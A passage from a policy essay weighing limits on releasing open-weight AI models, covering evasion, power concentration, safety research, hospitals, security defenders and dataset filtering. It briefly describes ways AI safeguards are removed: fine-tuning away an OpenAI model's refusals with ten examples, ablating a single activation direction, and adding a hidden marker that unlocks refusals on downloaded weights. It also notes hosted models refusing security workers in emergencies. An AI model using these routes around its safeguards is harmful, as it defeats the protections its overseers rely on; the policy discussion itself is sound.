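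These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels out the benefit. Neither includes the amount of activity that the restriction prevented, which is needed to compare gross and net effects. People who run open-weight models privately are already largely unsupervised, so a limit on new releases would not push them into unsupervised use.

Gomes also points out that hosted models share the main weakness of open ones. Researchers removed the safeguards of an OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. This is a good reason to include fine-tuning services in a mandate, but a weaker reason to exempt open-weight models, because a provider can inspect the training examples, fix the flaw and close the account, while the developer of a downloaded model can do none of these.

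The objection about power is harder to answer. If the best models were available only as hosted services, a few companies and the US and Chinese governments could decide who uses them and on what terms. Only 39 countries have public cloud centres, and 30 of those have the chips that AI needs. The United States holds about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15 per cent. For most other countries, adapting someone else's open-weight model is the only realistic way to control a capable model.

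A threshold that restricted only models near the frontier would leave these countries with many useful ones, and subsidised access to hosted models would also help. Neither measure would end their dependence on providers, which can raise prices or cut off customers, and these countries would fall further behind as frontier models improved. A threshold is therefore justified only if the models above it are dangerous enough to outweigh that loss, and it should rise as defences improve.

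Openness also makes safety research possible. Researchers needed access to the weights to discover that they could remove a model's refusals by changing a single direction in its internal activity. Vetted access would preserve some of this research, but it would suit established universities better than independent critics, especially if developers chose who got in. An outside body could do the vetting, though somewhat more slowly.

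Hospitals and other organisations that run models on their own premises to keep data confidential would not benefit from vetted research access. Most of them do not need a frontier model, so a narrow release rule would affect them much less than a general ban would. A hospital that did need one would have to trust a hosted service with its data or wait.

Security workers have the strongest claim to unrestricted models, because hosted models sometimes refuse to help them in an emergency, as Hugging Face found. Providers could approve defenders in advance. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that would let one model serve both approved defenders and other users. The model refuses dangerous questions unless the provider's server adds a hidden marker, and the server could add it only for approved users. The method cannot protect downloaded weights, because whoever runs them can add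 the marker. Advance approval also helps only those who applied before the attack, so small organisations would still benefit from a capable model they could run themselves. This is a reason not to filter hacking knowledge out of every open-weight model, even if filtering worked.

Filtering could also enable censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper about the misuse of alignment methods, warns that the same tools can remove historical events or political viewpoints. If someone filters a public dataset, other developers who train on it may unknowingly reproduce the gaps in their own models. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code but withheld the removed documents for safety reasons, so outsiders can inspect the method but not easily check every deletion. A government that required filtering could reduce the risk by specifying the subjects in law and letting independent reviewers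 see what developers removed. Open weights also offer some protection, because anyone who has the missing historical texts can train a downloaded model on them as easily as an attacker can restore the filtered biology.
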